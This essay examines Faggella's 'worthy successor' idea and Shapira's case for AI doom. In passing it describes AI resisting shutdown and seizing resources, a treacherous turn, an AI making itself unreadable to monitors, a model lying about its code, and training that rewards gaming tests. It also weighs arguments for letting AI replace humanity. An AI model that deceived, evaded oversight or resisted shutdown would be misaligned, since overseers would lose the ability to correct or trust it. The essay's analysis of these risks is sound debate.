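# Liron Shapira and Daniel Faggella on a "worthy successor" to humanity

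## The two speakers, their exchange and the idea of a successor

"Worthy successor" is Daniel Faggella's term for a posthuman intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that one would want it, rather than humanity, to shape the future. Faggella, who founded the AI market-research firm Emerj and hosts the interview podcast The Trajectory, argues that humanity should aim to create such a being. Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, is open to the idea in principle, but he thinks the superintelligent AI we are likely to get would kill everyone and leave nothing of value in our place. They disagree mostly about what AI companies will build and how good a mind would have to be before anyone should let it shape the future.

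### Doom and succession

A superintelligence is an AI far better than humans at achieving goals in almost every domain. In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, a May 2026 episode, Shapira used a chess analogy to explain what people can know about one in advance. A weak player cannot predict a much stronger opponent's next move but can predict who will win. His guest, the pseudonymous writer Lumpenspace, who wants AI to advance faster, replied that a mouse might just as well model a human as an agent that wins at taking cheese. Shapira conceded that cheese is not humanity's goal, but he still thought a mouse with a little reasoning power could predict that its territory would shrink once people moved in.

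Alignment means making an AI's goals match those its makers or humanity would endorse. P(Doom) is a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Estimates differ enormously among the people Shapira has debated. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts it at 99.999%, according to the episode notes in *Explore every episode of the podcast Doom Debates*. The economist Robin Hanson puts it below 1%. In a 2026 interview with Peter Clarke, Shapira repeated an earlier estimate of about 50% by 2050.

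Some of that spread comes from what each person counts as doom. When Shapira asked for a number, Lumpenspace put the chance of a universe with nothing of value in it close to zero, and the chance of a universe without biological humans within a generation or two at perhaps 30%. He objected to the word "eliminated" for the second outcome and preferred "superseded". In the same conversation, Shapira described doom as both everybody being dead and a future that "will suck". If humans died out and something splendid replaced them, only the first part of that description would fit. Faggella's proposal depends on this distinction between human extinction and a bad future.

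Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of life. Humans could lose control to AI without being replaced in this sense. In February 2026, Shapira devoted a short episode to Elon Musk's remark that humans cannot expect to stay in charge for long, since they will soon hold about 1% of all human and machine intelligence combined. Musk still hoped that humanity would flourish under AI overlords, whereas a successionist accepts that people may no longer be around. Shapira called Musk's plan "dangerously flimsy".

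Faggella's term is narrower than successionism because an AI must pass a test to count as "worthy". He asks whether the successor is conscious and whether it keeps creating value. Someone who applied that test strictly could welcome humanity's replacement in principle and still oppose every AI system now in development.

### Faggella and The Trajectory

Emerj is a company that focuses on business. Faggella makes his argument about the far future mainly on *The Trajectory*, where he interviews researchers, philosophers and people in policy. He describes its subject as the "realpolitik" of artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the range of a human mind) and of the transition to posthuman life. He asks his guests "what's after man", and how people should define and create a worthy successor. The guests he advertises include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now warns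 of its risks, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer, and the biologist Michael Levin.

Faggella takes for granted that AGI and the merger of humans with machines will expand life beyond humanity. For him, the open question is how to make that expansion go well. Because the definition allows for the merger, a posthuman mind could have begun as a person and need not be a machine that shares nothing with us.

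"Worthy Successor" is the show's second interview series, about the kinds of posthuman intelligence that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". The series had run to at least 21 episodes when Faggella interviewed John Smart, a futures theorist who directs the EvoDevo Institute. The episode notes refer listeners to Faggella's essay *A Worthy Successor*. Its subtitle, *The Purpose of AGI*, reflects the more contentious part of his position, that AGI has a purpose other than being a tool for people, which is how most companies sell AI.

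Smart's episode illustrates the reasoning the series attracts. He argues that intelligence evolves through constrained stages rather than at random, from chemistry to biology to nervous systems to digital cognition. In his account, AGI is another "meta-system transition", comparable in size to the appearance of cells or brains, and each transition brings a large jump in speed, agency and the capacity to model the world. If Smart is right, we have reason to expect a successor, and perhaps to think that resisting one is futile. But to support Faggella's conclusion, his theory would also need a theory of value that gives us reason to think the successor good, since speed, agency and modeling capacity are exactly what Shapira fears in a machine with the wrong goals.

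### Shapira and Doom Debates

The podcaster Theo Jaffee interviewed Shapira in December 2023 and introduced him as an entrepreneur, an angel investor and the chief executive of Relationship Hero, a counseling startup. Jaffee also described him as deeply involved in the rationalist movement, the community that grew up around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and others on clear thinking and the dangers of AI. Shapira often describes his position on AI as close to Yudkowsky's.

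Shapira calls himself a lifelong techno-optimist and a transhumanist, meaning that he welcomes the use of technology to change human beings past their present limits. In September 2023 he joined a long audio debate on X with Beff Jezos, the pseudonymous figurehead of "effective accelerationism", a movement that wants technology, including AI, to advance as fast as possible. Shapira writes in the notes on Play Podcasts' page for his podcast, *Doom Debates!*, that this was one of the experiences that made him see debating AI doom as his calling. In the first episode, dated 10 June 2024 in the Play Podcasts listing, he debated a guest who expected economic competition to keep AIs tolerably aligned.

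The show's stated mission is to "raise mainstream awareness of imminent extinction from AGI" and to build what Shapira calls the social infrastructure for high-quality debate. These purposes conflict slightly, because a campaigner wants a particular answer and a moderator isn't supposed to. Shapira is openly a campaigner. He belongs to PauseAI, a volunteer group that lobbies governments to halt the development of more capable AI. At the LessOnline conference in June 2026, he argued against anyone who would debate him that godlike superintelligence is coming soon, that we won't align the first superintelligent systems, and that even aligned superintelligence leads to a lethal equilibrium.

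His method offers some protection against one-sidedness. He typically opens an episode by asking the guest for a P(Doom), then works through what he calls the doom train, the chain of claims that leads to extinction, until they find the claim the guest rejects. The aim is to find the crux, the point on which one of them would have to change his mind to end the disagreement. Before debating Hanson in July 2024, he recorded an episode in which he argued Hanson's side against a fellow doomer, on the principle that being able to argue for a position proves you understand it. Some guests have shifted their views. Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, came on as an optimist and, by Shapira's account, admitted that he had not considered Shapira's counterarguments. The streamer Destiny raised his P(Doom) by the end of his episode.

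### What Shapira has said about Faggella's idea

No recording or transcript of a direct debate between Shapira and Faggella has been found, so its date, length and format are unknown, as is whether either man changed his mind. Their positions here come from what each has said elsewhere. Two episodes of Doom Debates touch on Faggella's work.

The earlier episode came out on 13 August 2024 and lasts 1 hour 26 minutes. Faggella does not take part. Shapira comments on Faggella's interview with Richard Sutton, a professor of computing science at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by trial, error and reward. Sutton calls AIs the "next step in human evolution" and rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. Shapira set out to find the crux of Sutton's disagreement with the doom position. The chapter on worthy and unworthy successors lasts 79 seconds.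 Shapira spends far more time on whether decentralized AIs would cooperate with people, and one chapter covers the "treacherous turn", a scenario in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to win.

Shapira's attitude to the idea itself is clearer in the debate with Lumpenspace, published on 7 May 2026. There he credited Faggella with inventing or popularizing the phrase "worthy successor" (the transcript garbles the name as "Danielle Fogela") and accepted the idea behind it. He did not need his descendants to carry his physical genes, and he could imagine a good future with no biological humans, populated by uploaded people (human minds running on computers) or other digital successors. His complaint was that people who admit such cases "open the door too wide" and end up endorsing whatever conquers everything in the next ten or twenty years, even if it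 resembles a cancer. He had Hanson chiefly in mind, as the champion of the view that AIs are our descendants and that this is fine.

That charge is about where an argument tends to lead, and it does not show that Faggella has followed it there. He runs a series of interviews on what would make a successor worthy, so he has at least set some limits on which successors would qualify. Whether those limits are strict enough depends on his criteria.

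### The company the idea keeps

Successionism has supporters well beyond Faggella's show, though it is hard to say how many. As Shapira describes them, Sutton and Hanson are both at least close to holding this view. Lumpenspace had 22,000 followers on X when Shapira introduced him, and had organized a conference in Berkeley for people who want technology to advance faster. Those followers and attendees might not all accept being replaced, and Lumpenspace himself remembered the conference as a mixture of accelerationists and doomers.

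Lumpenspace holds a version of the view with no test of worthiness. "I don't care whether it's a successor or worthy successor", he told Shapira. He expects any superintelligence to create far more value than exists now, though of a type we cannot understand and might even find horrible. His main argument is an analogy with our own ancestors. An Australopithecus shown a modern city or a museum would have been terrified. If those early hominins had managed to align us to their goals, he argues, the world would contain more murder and no art, and we are glad they failed. He concludes that we should not hobble our own successors merely because we cannot understand them.

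The comparison cannot separate good successions from bad ones. We benefited from the succession it describes, and any being that displaced its predecessors and liked its own life would presumably be glad that they had failed to stop it. The same would be true of an AI with worthless goals, if it could be glad of anything.

Shapira replied that values may change between generations without a complete break. Many past societies would have condemned the modern acceptance of homosexuality. But he guessed that if you described modern life in full to everyone who has ever lived, at least 20% would dislike certain parts and still judge that we had looked after the future well. Lumpenspace thought most would be horrified. Neither has any data, and it is not clear why 20% approval should be enough.

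Lumpenspace then asked why Shapira consulted humans from 5,000 years ago and not creatures from a million years ago, given that doomers like to compare the gap between us and a superintelligence to the gap between an ant and a human. Shapira answered that humans can ask what the world will be like in a hundred years and rats cannot. He argued that human thought has crossed a threshold of generality above which a mind can consider most of the interesting questions, even if far better thinkers could still crush it. Lumpenspace called it an "incredible coincidence" that the threshold should be right at the human level.

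Faggella has a stake in this point, which puts him closer to Shapira than to Lumpenspace. If humans cannot understand what a higher intelligence would value, nobody can tell a worthy successor from an unworthy one. Faggella has now asked more than twenty guests what would make a successor worthy, and in doing so he assumes that people can judge.

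## A successor that is conscious and goes on creating value

Faggella says a worthy successor must be conscious and must have what he calls autopoiesis, the open-ended growth of new powers and new forms of value. He has argued for the idea in public since at least May 2024, when he discussed it for about fifteen minutes in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024). He also discussed it with the journalist Robert Wright in *AI After Us* (2026), recorded on 7 January 2026. One chapter of that conversation covers whether it matters if an AI is sentient, and the next covers the two traits of a worthy successor.

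### The two traits

A being is conscious if it has any experiences. An AI that ran a hospital might detect every patient's pain and relieve it better than any nurse, yet experience nothing itself. Sentience is slightly narrower, since it requires experiences that feel good or bad. Faggella's hopes for posthuman life depend on sentience too, because he talks about bliss as well as awareness.

Faggella usually compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. At a symposium he organized in New York in September 2025, he suggested that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). In his view, humanity may not be the best torch, and because the flame is what matters, we should be willing to pass it to a better one.

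The evolution of eyes roughly illustrates the second trait. Before any animal could see, nothing could enjoy colors or paintings, and an eyeless creature could not have listed what it was missing. Sight was a new power that made new kinds of value possible. Faggella wants a successor that keeps developing such powers and creating new value long after humans can no longer follow.

"Autopoiesis" is a confusing name for that. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term in the 1970s for systems that continually regenerate their own parts, as a living cell does. A bacterium is autopoietic in their sense even if its descendants are still bacteria a billion years later. Faggella wants something closer to the opposite, a mind that keeps turning into something new. Much of the debate about whether machines can be conscious uses the biological sense, so its conclusions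 do not automatically apply to his second trait.

### From one stage of life to an heir

Laid out in steps, Faggella's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Humans are one stage in the development of life, which began with single cells and has no obvious reason to stop with us. (Factual.)
2. Minds with richer experience and far greater creative powers than ours are possible, and some of them could be machines. (Factual, and disputed.)
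3. Humanity matters because it is conscious and creates value. Belonging to our species adds nothing on top of that. (Moral.)
4. A mind with much more of both would therefore matter more than we do. (Moral.)
5. If such a mind were also more capable than us, it should steer the future. (Moral.)
6. So a great enough mind could deserve to inherit the future from humanity. (The conclusion, which is moral.)

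The first step is the least controversial, and some of Faggella's guests go further. In The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*, the British cosmologist describes humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and artificial minds that design their own successors. Faggella doesn't need a forecast that strong, because his conclusion is about what a greater mind would deserve, and it could be true even if nobody ever builds one.

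At the symposium, Faggella defended the third step by mocking the alternative, which would "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes". Shapira agrees at least in part, since he doesn't insist on biological descendants. But that doesn't commit him to requiring either of Faggella's two traits in a successor, or to thinking that being human doesn't matter.

Vox rejects the third step, arguing that things have value only to someone, not from a cosmic vantage point, and that "we're valuable to us." Faggella has a partial answer, because a conscious successor's life could be valuable to the successor itself. He requires consciousness for exactly this reason. But this doesn't answer the second half of Vox's objection, that we may have reason to favor ourselves even if another being's life contains more of what matters.

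The fourth step has some support in ordinary moral thinking, since most people give a human life priority over a frog's. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks whether something could have higher moral standing than us, as we do over the frog. It could do so most straightforwardly by having much more of whatever gives us moral standing. For a classical utilitarian, who grounds moral standing in pleasure and pain, a machine capable of vastly more happiness than a person might deserve much greater weight.

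*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, by Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, argues only that if certain ethical principles are correct, humanity deserves a radical loss of priority. A reader might accept the principles and demote humanity, as Faggella does, or might find the demotion so absurd that the principles must be wrong. Faggella's argument gives readers who reject the principles little reason to change their minds.

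The fifth step looks weakest by ordinary intuitions about government, because mattering more is different from deserving to rule. Most people don't think the person with the greatest capacity for joy should be president. Faggella's definition requires capability as well as moral value, which rules out a happy but incompetent successor. But a being could be happy, inventive and highly competent while caring about nobody else.

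Wright spent more than six minutes of the interview on whether Faggella is a "successionist". By the definition used so far, he is a conditional one, because he would welcome AI taking humanity's place if it had the right traits. They also discussed succession scenarios to avoid. According to Vox, some people at the New York symposium did not call themselves successionists, and several hoped that humans would merge with AI. In *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, an earlier interview, Faggella sorts views of the future into preservation, progression and ascension, and separately asks whether getting there should involve control, collaboration or openness.

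### Three imagined successors

Suppose an AI with no experiences spreads through the galaxy, builds telescopes the size of planets and proves theorems no human could state. It also composes music, because composing helped it in training. It keeps gaining new powers, but it fails Faggella's first test because it isn't conscious. In his terms, it is a torch with no flame. Whether it passes the second test, that it goes on creating value, depends on whether a symphony that nobody experiences has any value.

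At least one person in Faggella's circle seems ready to accept this successor anyway. A researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that it would be okay if humans did not survive, since AIs train on human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. The same reasoning would apply to a large enough library, and it does not show that the AIs would be conscious or go on creating value, as Faggella's criteria require.

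A trillion digital minds might contentedly repeat the same pleasant afternoon until the stars burn out, never learning anything. They would be sentient and their lives would be good, but they would fail the second test. A classical utilitarian may object that the repetition doesn't matter if the afternoon is pleasant enough. Faggella could answer that these minds have settled for the first good thing they found when most of what is worth having may still be undiscovered. At the symposium he spoke of forms of moral value we "could never even dream of". That answer will persuade only people who already think variety or discovery matters beyond the happiness it brings.

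Stagnation is also a practical risk, because a civilization that cannot change may not survive a change in its surroundings. Robin Hanson's episode in Faggella's series is titled "A Successor Must be Adaptive", but a society could adapt without creating any new kind of value.

The third successor is a community of minds that feel, enjoy living, and keep inventing new sciences, senses and kinds of friendship. It passes both tests, and it is the case Faggella hopes for. If each new sense brought a new type of agony, the minds would still be conscious and still growing in power. But they would pass the second test only if "forms of value" meant any new kind of experience, rather than only good things. Given his talk of bliss, Faggella plainly means only good things, and a careful statement of the criteria would need to say so.

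### Verifying consciousness in a machine

Researchers have no generally accepted test for machine consciousness. We infer that other people are conscious because they have brains like ours and behave as we do when we are in pain. A machine may share only the behavior, and in a language model that behavior is weak evidence. The model is trained on many human descriptions of grief and delight, so it can produce a convincing one whether or not it feels anything.

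Susan Schneider, a philosopher who has appeared on Faggella's series, proposed a way around this with the astrophysicist Edwin Turner in 2017. They suggested keeping a developing AI away from human talk about consciousness and seeing whether it arrives on its own at ideas such as an inner life or a mind that outlasts its body. A model trained on the internet doesn't meet the first condition. An AI that never raised such ideas might still be conscious but have no interest in philosophy, like many animals.

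The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that software alone could ever produce consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He concludes that real artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trajectories, though more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. If Seth is right, Faggella's first criterion rules out nearly everything AI companies are building, and a worthy successor would require a very different kind of machine.

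Seth's case rests partly on autopoiesis in the biological sense. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* (2025), Schwitzgebel does not see why consciousness should require it, and he describes an AI system that he thinks would minimally meet the definition. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge, focused on value in his interview with Faggella, arguing that many of the qualities we associate with life, intelligence and moral worth may not be confined to biology.

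The same uncertainty applies to living things. *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (Thompson, 2025) examines the view that every organism has feelings. A bacterium swims toward sugar and away from poison, so in some sense it responds to what is good or bad for it. Thompson finds a plausible case for calling it sentient, but sees a gap between responding to value and feeling it. He also finds the case for limiting sentience to animals inconclusive. If the question is still open for bacteria, which share our ancestry and which biologists can take apart, I don't expect anyone to settle it quickly for an artificial mind.

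If we wrongly deny that an AI is conscious, we may mistreat or hold back a being that matters. There may be nobody left to have experiences or notice the error if we let an AI replace us in the mistaken belief that it is conscious.

Faggella has responded by making consciousness a condition and putting the problem to people who study consciousness. The Trajectory's *Susan Schneider* episode is subtitled "Intelligence Is Everywhere, Consciousness Maybe Not". Another guest, Michael Johnson, describes his work as "how to turn consciousness into a real science." The condition also appears in the title of Rees's episode, "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

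Nobody can check whether a system is conscious, so the effect of requiring consciousness depends on who has the burden of proof. Requiring builders to show that their system is conscious would rule out a handover for a long time, whereas a fluent machine could pass tomorrow if skeptics had to show that it isn't. Faggella also runs a separate series on governing AGI, with at least eleven episodes, and the notes to The Trajectory's *Benjamin Bratton* episode point listeners to his essay on a "Goldilocks Zone" of AGI governance. The phrase suggests that he thinks control can be too tight or too loose.

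### Whether anyone could build towards the criteria

Even with a perfect consciousness detector, engineers would not know when they had built a worthy successor. Humans already have both traits, since they are conscious and have produced mathematics, jazz and modern medicine in a very short time by evolutionary standards. A worthy successor must therefore exceed us by some margin. The two traits alone do not determine how large that margin should be or how to trade one trait against the other, for example whether a mind with ten times our creativity and half our depth of feeling would qualify.

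The second trait makes Faggella's assumption that people can judge a successor harder to defend, because he wants the successor to create forms of value that nobody can yet imagine. The stranger its values are, the harder it is to tell a moral discovery from a malfunction. We could perhaps judge its early steps, as a child can tell that an adult is kind without understanding the adult's work, but we could not evaluate its whole development in advance.

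Faggella's best defense is to treat the criteria as a research program, and the guests on his series bring their own views. Joe Carlsmith, who works on AI alignment and the foundations of value, proposes a wiser civilization that uses AI and need not be a single being. Stephen Wolfram's episode is about whether a "successor" exists at all. Exploring different views is a reasonable way to investigate a concept, but it means nobody yet has a specification to give an AI company.

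The two traits are vague and close to useless today as a guide to what to build. They are more useful as a minimum that a candidate must meet before anyone considers handing over power. Even without an exact threshold, people can reject an AI that shows no sign of experience, or one that would permanently keep the world as it is now.

### Other traits that may matter

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, offers a longer list in "Should the Future Be Human?" (2024). He starts with a quarrel in which Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism for preferring humans to digital minds. Alexander agrees with Faggella about consciousness, and thinks its disappearance might be a total loss. He would also be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were distinct individuals and cared about things like art, philosophy and science.

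These do not all come with intelligence. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would still study physics, because physics would help it make them. But music may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work, and some art may come from the wish to impress other individuals. Ruthless optimization for a single goal could eliminate both.

Faggella's second trait probably covers curiosity and might cover art in a broad sense, but it does not cover individuality. A single vast mind that filled the galaxy, felt intensely and never stopped inventing, with no one else to love or argue with, would pass both of Faggella's tests, yet Alexander would hesitate over it. Faggella could reply that a preference for many separate minds is what you would expect from a social primate. But the same reply would work against almost any trait you added, including consciousness, which we also value because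 of the kind of creature we are. Alexander would be uneasy even about a successor with everything on his list if it took our place by force.

Kindness is missing too, or at least a disposition to take other beings' interests seriously. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for giving most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on philosophy and change their values as a result. Such reflection resembles Faggella's open-ended growth, applied to ethics, and would give a successor some way to notice that it was treating others badly. But reflection can go wrong if a mind starts with bad values or doesn't care whether its values are correct. Bentham's Bulldog would hand over decisions only once the AIs are "aligned, coherent, and well-tested".

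## A superintelligence built soon with today's methods

Shapira doubts that AI companies can meet that standard with the methods they use now, and he expects them to build a superintelligence anyway. His argument, as he made it in three recordings from 2026, runs like this:

1. Companies will probably build an AI far better than people at steering events toward a goal, and do it within a decade or two.
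2. Such an AI could overpower humanity.
3. Intelligence does not supply good goals, so a brilliant mind can want something worthless.
4. Almost any goal gives a powerful AI a reason to take resources and stop people from interfering.
5. Current training methods cannot reliably make an AI care about people.
6. So the first superintelligence will probably take control, and we will die or lose nearly everything worth having.

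To disagree with Faggella, Shapira must also claim that whatever replaces us would have no value. An AI that killed everyone and then led a rich conscious life might still meet Faggella's criteria, even if the killing was wrong.

### Dates and probabilities

At LessOnline on 6 June 2026, Shapira (2026) began with the first of his three claims, that godlike superintelligence is coming soon. By "soon" he meant roughly by 2036, though he would still count 2050. By "godlike" he meant as startling as the civilization of 2046 would be to a person from the year zero. One challenger objected that training such an AI might take more power than the Earth has available. Shapira replied that a human brain runs on 20 watts. The challenger then guessed that superintelligence wouldn't arrive until 2032, which Shapira accepted as soon.

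At LessOnline, Shapira called the probability of doom high but didn't repeat the estimate of 50% by 2050 that he had given Lumpenspace a month earlier. He gave the same estimate to Peter Clarke in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, a couple of weeks after the conference, but defined doom as the permanent loss of more than 99% of all future value. He put the chance of disaster by the early 2030s at 40%, so most of the danger he sees comes within a few years. He also saw a 10% chance of "foom", a sudden runaway in which an AI rapidly improves itself, within the next year or two.

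The 50% is a rough figure. Shapira told Clarke that he doesn't really disagree with a guest who says 12%, and that he uses the number mainly to distinguish his view from that of people who say 0.01%. He told Lumpenspace he would be shocked if superintelligence took more than 10 or 20 years, but left at least a 10% chance that it would. If he thinks superintelligence is about 90% likely before 2050 and doom about 50% likely, he gives us a bit less than an even chance of surviving superintelligence. His slogans sound much more certain, such as his second LessOnline claim, "We won't align the first ASIs".

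Shapira's guests have mostly attacked particular scenarios for how an AI would defeat humanity. Lumpenspace spent ten minutes on one in which microscopic robots secretly spread across the world and kill everyone at the same moment. He argued that a billion robots would need more radio bandwidth than exists, and that no amount of intelligence removes physical limits on moving and sending data. Shapira replied that an AI could take over with the technology of 2026, just by using the internet and understanding human psychology. Lumpenspace's objections may well rule out the robot scenario, but they don't show that we're safe, since, as he said himself, "humanity can die in other ways."

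### Could a superintelligence want something worthless?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent with almost any level of intelligence can have almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will have the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

Suppose a superintelligent factory manager ends up with only one goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. The orthogonality thesis implies that it could understand physics, markets and human feelings, and even know that people find its goal absurd, without its goal weakening. Instrumental convergence implies that it will seek steel and electricity to make more paperclips. It will also try to stop an engineer who is about to switch it off, because it can't make paperclips once it is off. It needn't hate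 anyone to do this. Its early actions would be much the same if its goal were to make postage stamps.

Lumpenspace accepted that AI would become vastly more intelligent than us, but thought it could never fill the universe with paperclips because "it's boring". Shapira asked him to imagine a program that can plot a route to any target and is given paperclips as its target, and then asked where the boredom would come from if nobody had put it there.

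Lumpenspace made a better argument from animals. He said that a thermostat has one fixed goal, that more complex creatures have more varied goals, and that at around the level of primates or crows they begin to examine and change their goals. He thinks this is what intelligence is for, so nothing could combine "godlike means" with "insect-like ends". Shapira offered a counterexample, the sushi master in the documentary *Jiro Dreams of Sushi*, as a clever man with a narrow aim. Lumpenspace answered that you can't imagine John von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century, setting out to be the world's best sudoku player.

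Von Neumann and the crow both evolved under conditions where curiosity was often useful. Engineers train machines differently, so the pattern may not carry over. A mind free to revise its goals also wouldn't necessarily choose better ones, because it would judge any revision by what it already cares about. A paperclip maximizer that considered taking up poetry would foresee fewer paperclips and decide against it. Shapira made a similar point: if all he wanted was the world's most expensive mansion, he would turn himself into a better businessman than Jeff Bezos, and he would still want the mansion.

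Later in the debate, Lumpenspace granted that an AI could pursue an uninteresting goal, but said that rivals that wanted intelligence for its own sake would outcompete it. Shapira answered that the paperclip AI can pursue intelligence as a means until nobody can stop it. That seems right, because the two kinds of AI would behave much the same during the competition, and the difference would show only after one of them had won.

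Lumpenspace's remaining argument was that self-improvement changes what a mind wants, because nature tends to turn means into ends. For example, people have sex for fun and use contraception. This is decent evidence that goals can drift, but it supports Shapira's position at least as much. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, but humans often want other things. A company that selects an AI for being helpful could likewise end up with one that wants something else.

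Even if Lumpenspace is right about boredom, his optimism offers very little to anyone who wants a worthy successor. An AI could have complicated goals without feeling anything. He also doesn't know what morality a superintelligence would have, and he concedes that its world might look horrible to us.

Clarke has argued, more hopefully, that greater intelligence brings better values. Challenging Shapira at LessOnline, he said that children step on ants for fun but grow out of it, and that loggers leave valuable forests standing because of the spotted owl. He thought we would matter more to an AI than owls do to us because we are its mother. Shapira replied that people spare ants mainly because ants aren't in the way. If we could use every cubic centimeter of space, he said, the ants would be occupying valuable land.

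The owl is a harder case for him, since people gave up money to protect it. But some of those people already cared about wildlife. The example shows that the powerful sometimes restrain themselves to protect the weak, but it doesn't explain how an AI would come to care. In the later interview, Shapira said he could not see what would make a superintelligence that didn't value humanity start to value it. He didn't expect trade to do it, because a superintelligence could build better things than we could sell it. If it was curious about human societies, it could study a few people and then kill them.

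Clarke agreed that his view amounts to moral realism, which Shapira described as the idea that the universe embeds some morality. Shapira called such arguments "cope" and gave them no chance. He is too confident, because philosophers still disagree about whether a mind could fully understand that something is wrong and be completely unmoved by it. If no mind could, the orthogonality thesis would fail for minds that understood enough ethics. It would still be reckless to build a superintelligence in the hope that ethics works this way.

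### Training an AI to care

Under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence with worthless goals is possible. Shapira argues that we are likely to get one because of how companies train AI. They reward a model for good outputs and penalize it for bad ones, without seeing much of what produces the outputs. Shapira compares the result to a student who gets an A by spotting inconsistencies in the answer options and catching a reflection of the answer sheet. The teacher thinks the student is brilliant, even though the student knows nothing about the subject. With an AI, the trouble would come once it was too powerful for anyone to test again.

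Ishan, a challenger at LessOnline, thought this assumed too much. He argued that a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, starts out blank, so it has no original wish to kill anyone for training to cover up. He said that when Anthropic's model Claude lies about having written good code, it does so because Anthropic accidentally trained it to.

Shapira's argument doesn't require an AI to have a hidden hatred of humanity, and Ishan is right that there is no reason to expect one. Indifference alone made the paperclip maker dangerous. An AI whose makers accidentally taught it to lie is still misaligned, because they didn't want it to lie, and Shapira worries about this kind of accident.

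Shapira himself gave a weaker answer. He said someone could have predicted, before life existed on Earth, that self-copying organisms would arise and spread. He called self-copying superintelligent programs the next such "attractor state", a condition the world tends to fall into. Ishan replied that we believe in the spread of life because we have evidence of it. Shapira was more convincing about computer viruses, some of which did far more damage than their authors intended. He expects companies like OpenAI and Anthropic to mean well for the most part but lose control of something in the same way.

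Another challenger, Slava, thought people would see the trouble coming. He expects advanced AI to look like a company, with many agents passing readable messages that weaker and safer AIs can check. Shapira accepted that such a system would be open to inspection by default, but he worried that an AI that had started to care about copying itself would have a reason to make itself hard to read. That is plausible once such an AI exists, but Slava's monitors might catch the AI developing that goal if the change is slow enough to notice.

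Shapira told Clarke that today's models are helpful 99.99% of the time and don't seem to be rebelling. He predicts that this will break down when AIs can pursue an aim from start to finish without waiting for a person's next instruction, and he admits that he is predicting a sudden change in a trend that has looked good so far. The trend isn't very reassuring if none of these models has had the chance to take over. But Shapira can't point to a trend that supports him either, so his prediction depends on the theory.

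Most of Shapira's P(Doom) comes from this failure to align the first superintelligent systems. His third LessOnline claim, that even aligned superintelligence is lethal, adds less to it. In that scenario AIs obey their owners, but many rivals have one and none has a safe lead, as in a nuclear arms race with fifty countries instead of two. Several challengers objected that the first company to build one would stop the others. Shapira conceded that a single aligned AI in charge could work, and that very intelligent rivals might negotiate a peace, but he doubted that the world would reach either arrangement in time.

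The claim that our replacement would be worthless has the least argument behind it. Shapira pictures an AI that fills most of its territory with dumb copies of itself and posts intelligent sentinels and researchers at the edge. The copies would add nothing of value if they feel nothing. The sentinels and researchers are harder to dismiss, because minds that clever might be conscious. If they were, the territory would contain some experiences, though nobody has much reason to expect good ones.

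### What Faggella expects from the race

Faggella thinks a succession could go badly. His interview with Wright has a chapter on succession scenarios to avoid, and the overtime segment for paying subscribers covers "Dan's cosmic p(doom)" and how "AI moguls rationalize their race to AGI". "Rationalize" is unflattering, but the word may be Wright's. None of this is a forecast of what the race will produce.

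Faggella's fullest statement on the race is *The International Governance of AI*, an essay from around 2019. In it, he treats an arms race as the default for any powerful new technology, because people and nations act in their own interest and want unchallenged power. He thought a war over advanced AI could end in human extinction. He expected very powerful AI to become viable between about 2040 and 2060, much later than Shapira does, but he may have changed his mind since.

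In a list of obstacles to governance, Faggella allows that an ungoverned race might produce a far more capable AI, better able to survive, learn and populate the galaxy, but he adds that nobody can tell which paths would lead to more or less suffering. This is the closest the essay comes to predicting that a race would create a worthy successor. His definition requires moral value as well as capability, so an AI that was only the most capable would meet half of it. He doesn't seem to count on a race to produce a worthy successor, but he doesn't rule it out.

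### A treaty to steer and a treaty to stop

Faggella's remedy was a global body with two jobs. The first, which he calls steering, is to keep a map of possible futures and decide which to move toward. Emerj's *The SDGs of Strong Artificial Intelligence* makes a related complaint about the United Nations' development goals, which cover needs like food and the relief of poverty but don't help humanity choose among long-term futures. The second job, transparency, is to set rules for AI development and catch anyone who stockpiles the technology or develops it recklessly. Faggella has repeatedly returned to the subject on his podcast, including in *Why AGI Demands New Global Coordination*, where Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, argues that new forms of power set off races to exploit them that tend to end badly without coordination.

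Shapira belongs to PauseAI, which wants a halt instead. With Clarke he defended Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an international treaty that elected governments would adopt and enforce. He resented the suggestion that Yudkowsky wants to bomb data centers. He said an airstrike would come only at the end of a long escalation against someone who broke the treaty and refused to shut down peacefully. He doesn't think it matters much which company builds superintelligence, since none of them knows how to make it safe.

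These policies are more similar than the two men's reputations suggest. Both require an international body that can monitor AI developers and restrain the reckless ones. Faggella writes that humanity may be able to slow the evolution of intelligence but can't stop it, and a temporary pause is a way of slowing it. The two men would probably disagree about what counts as reckless, because Shapira already considers everyone doing frontier AI research reckless.

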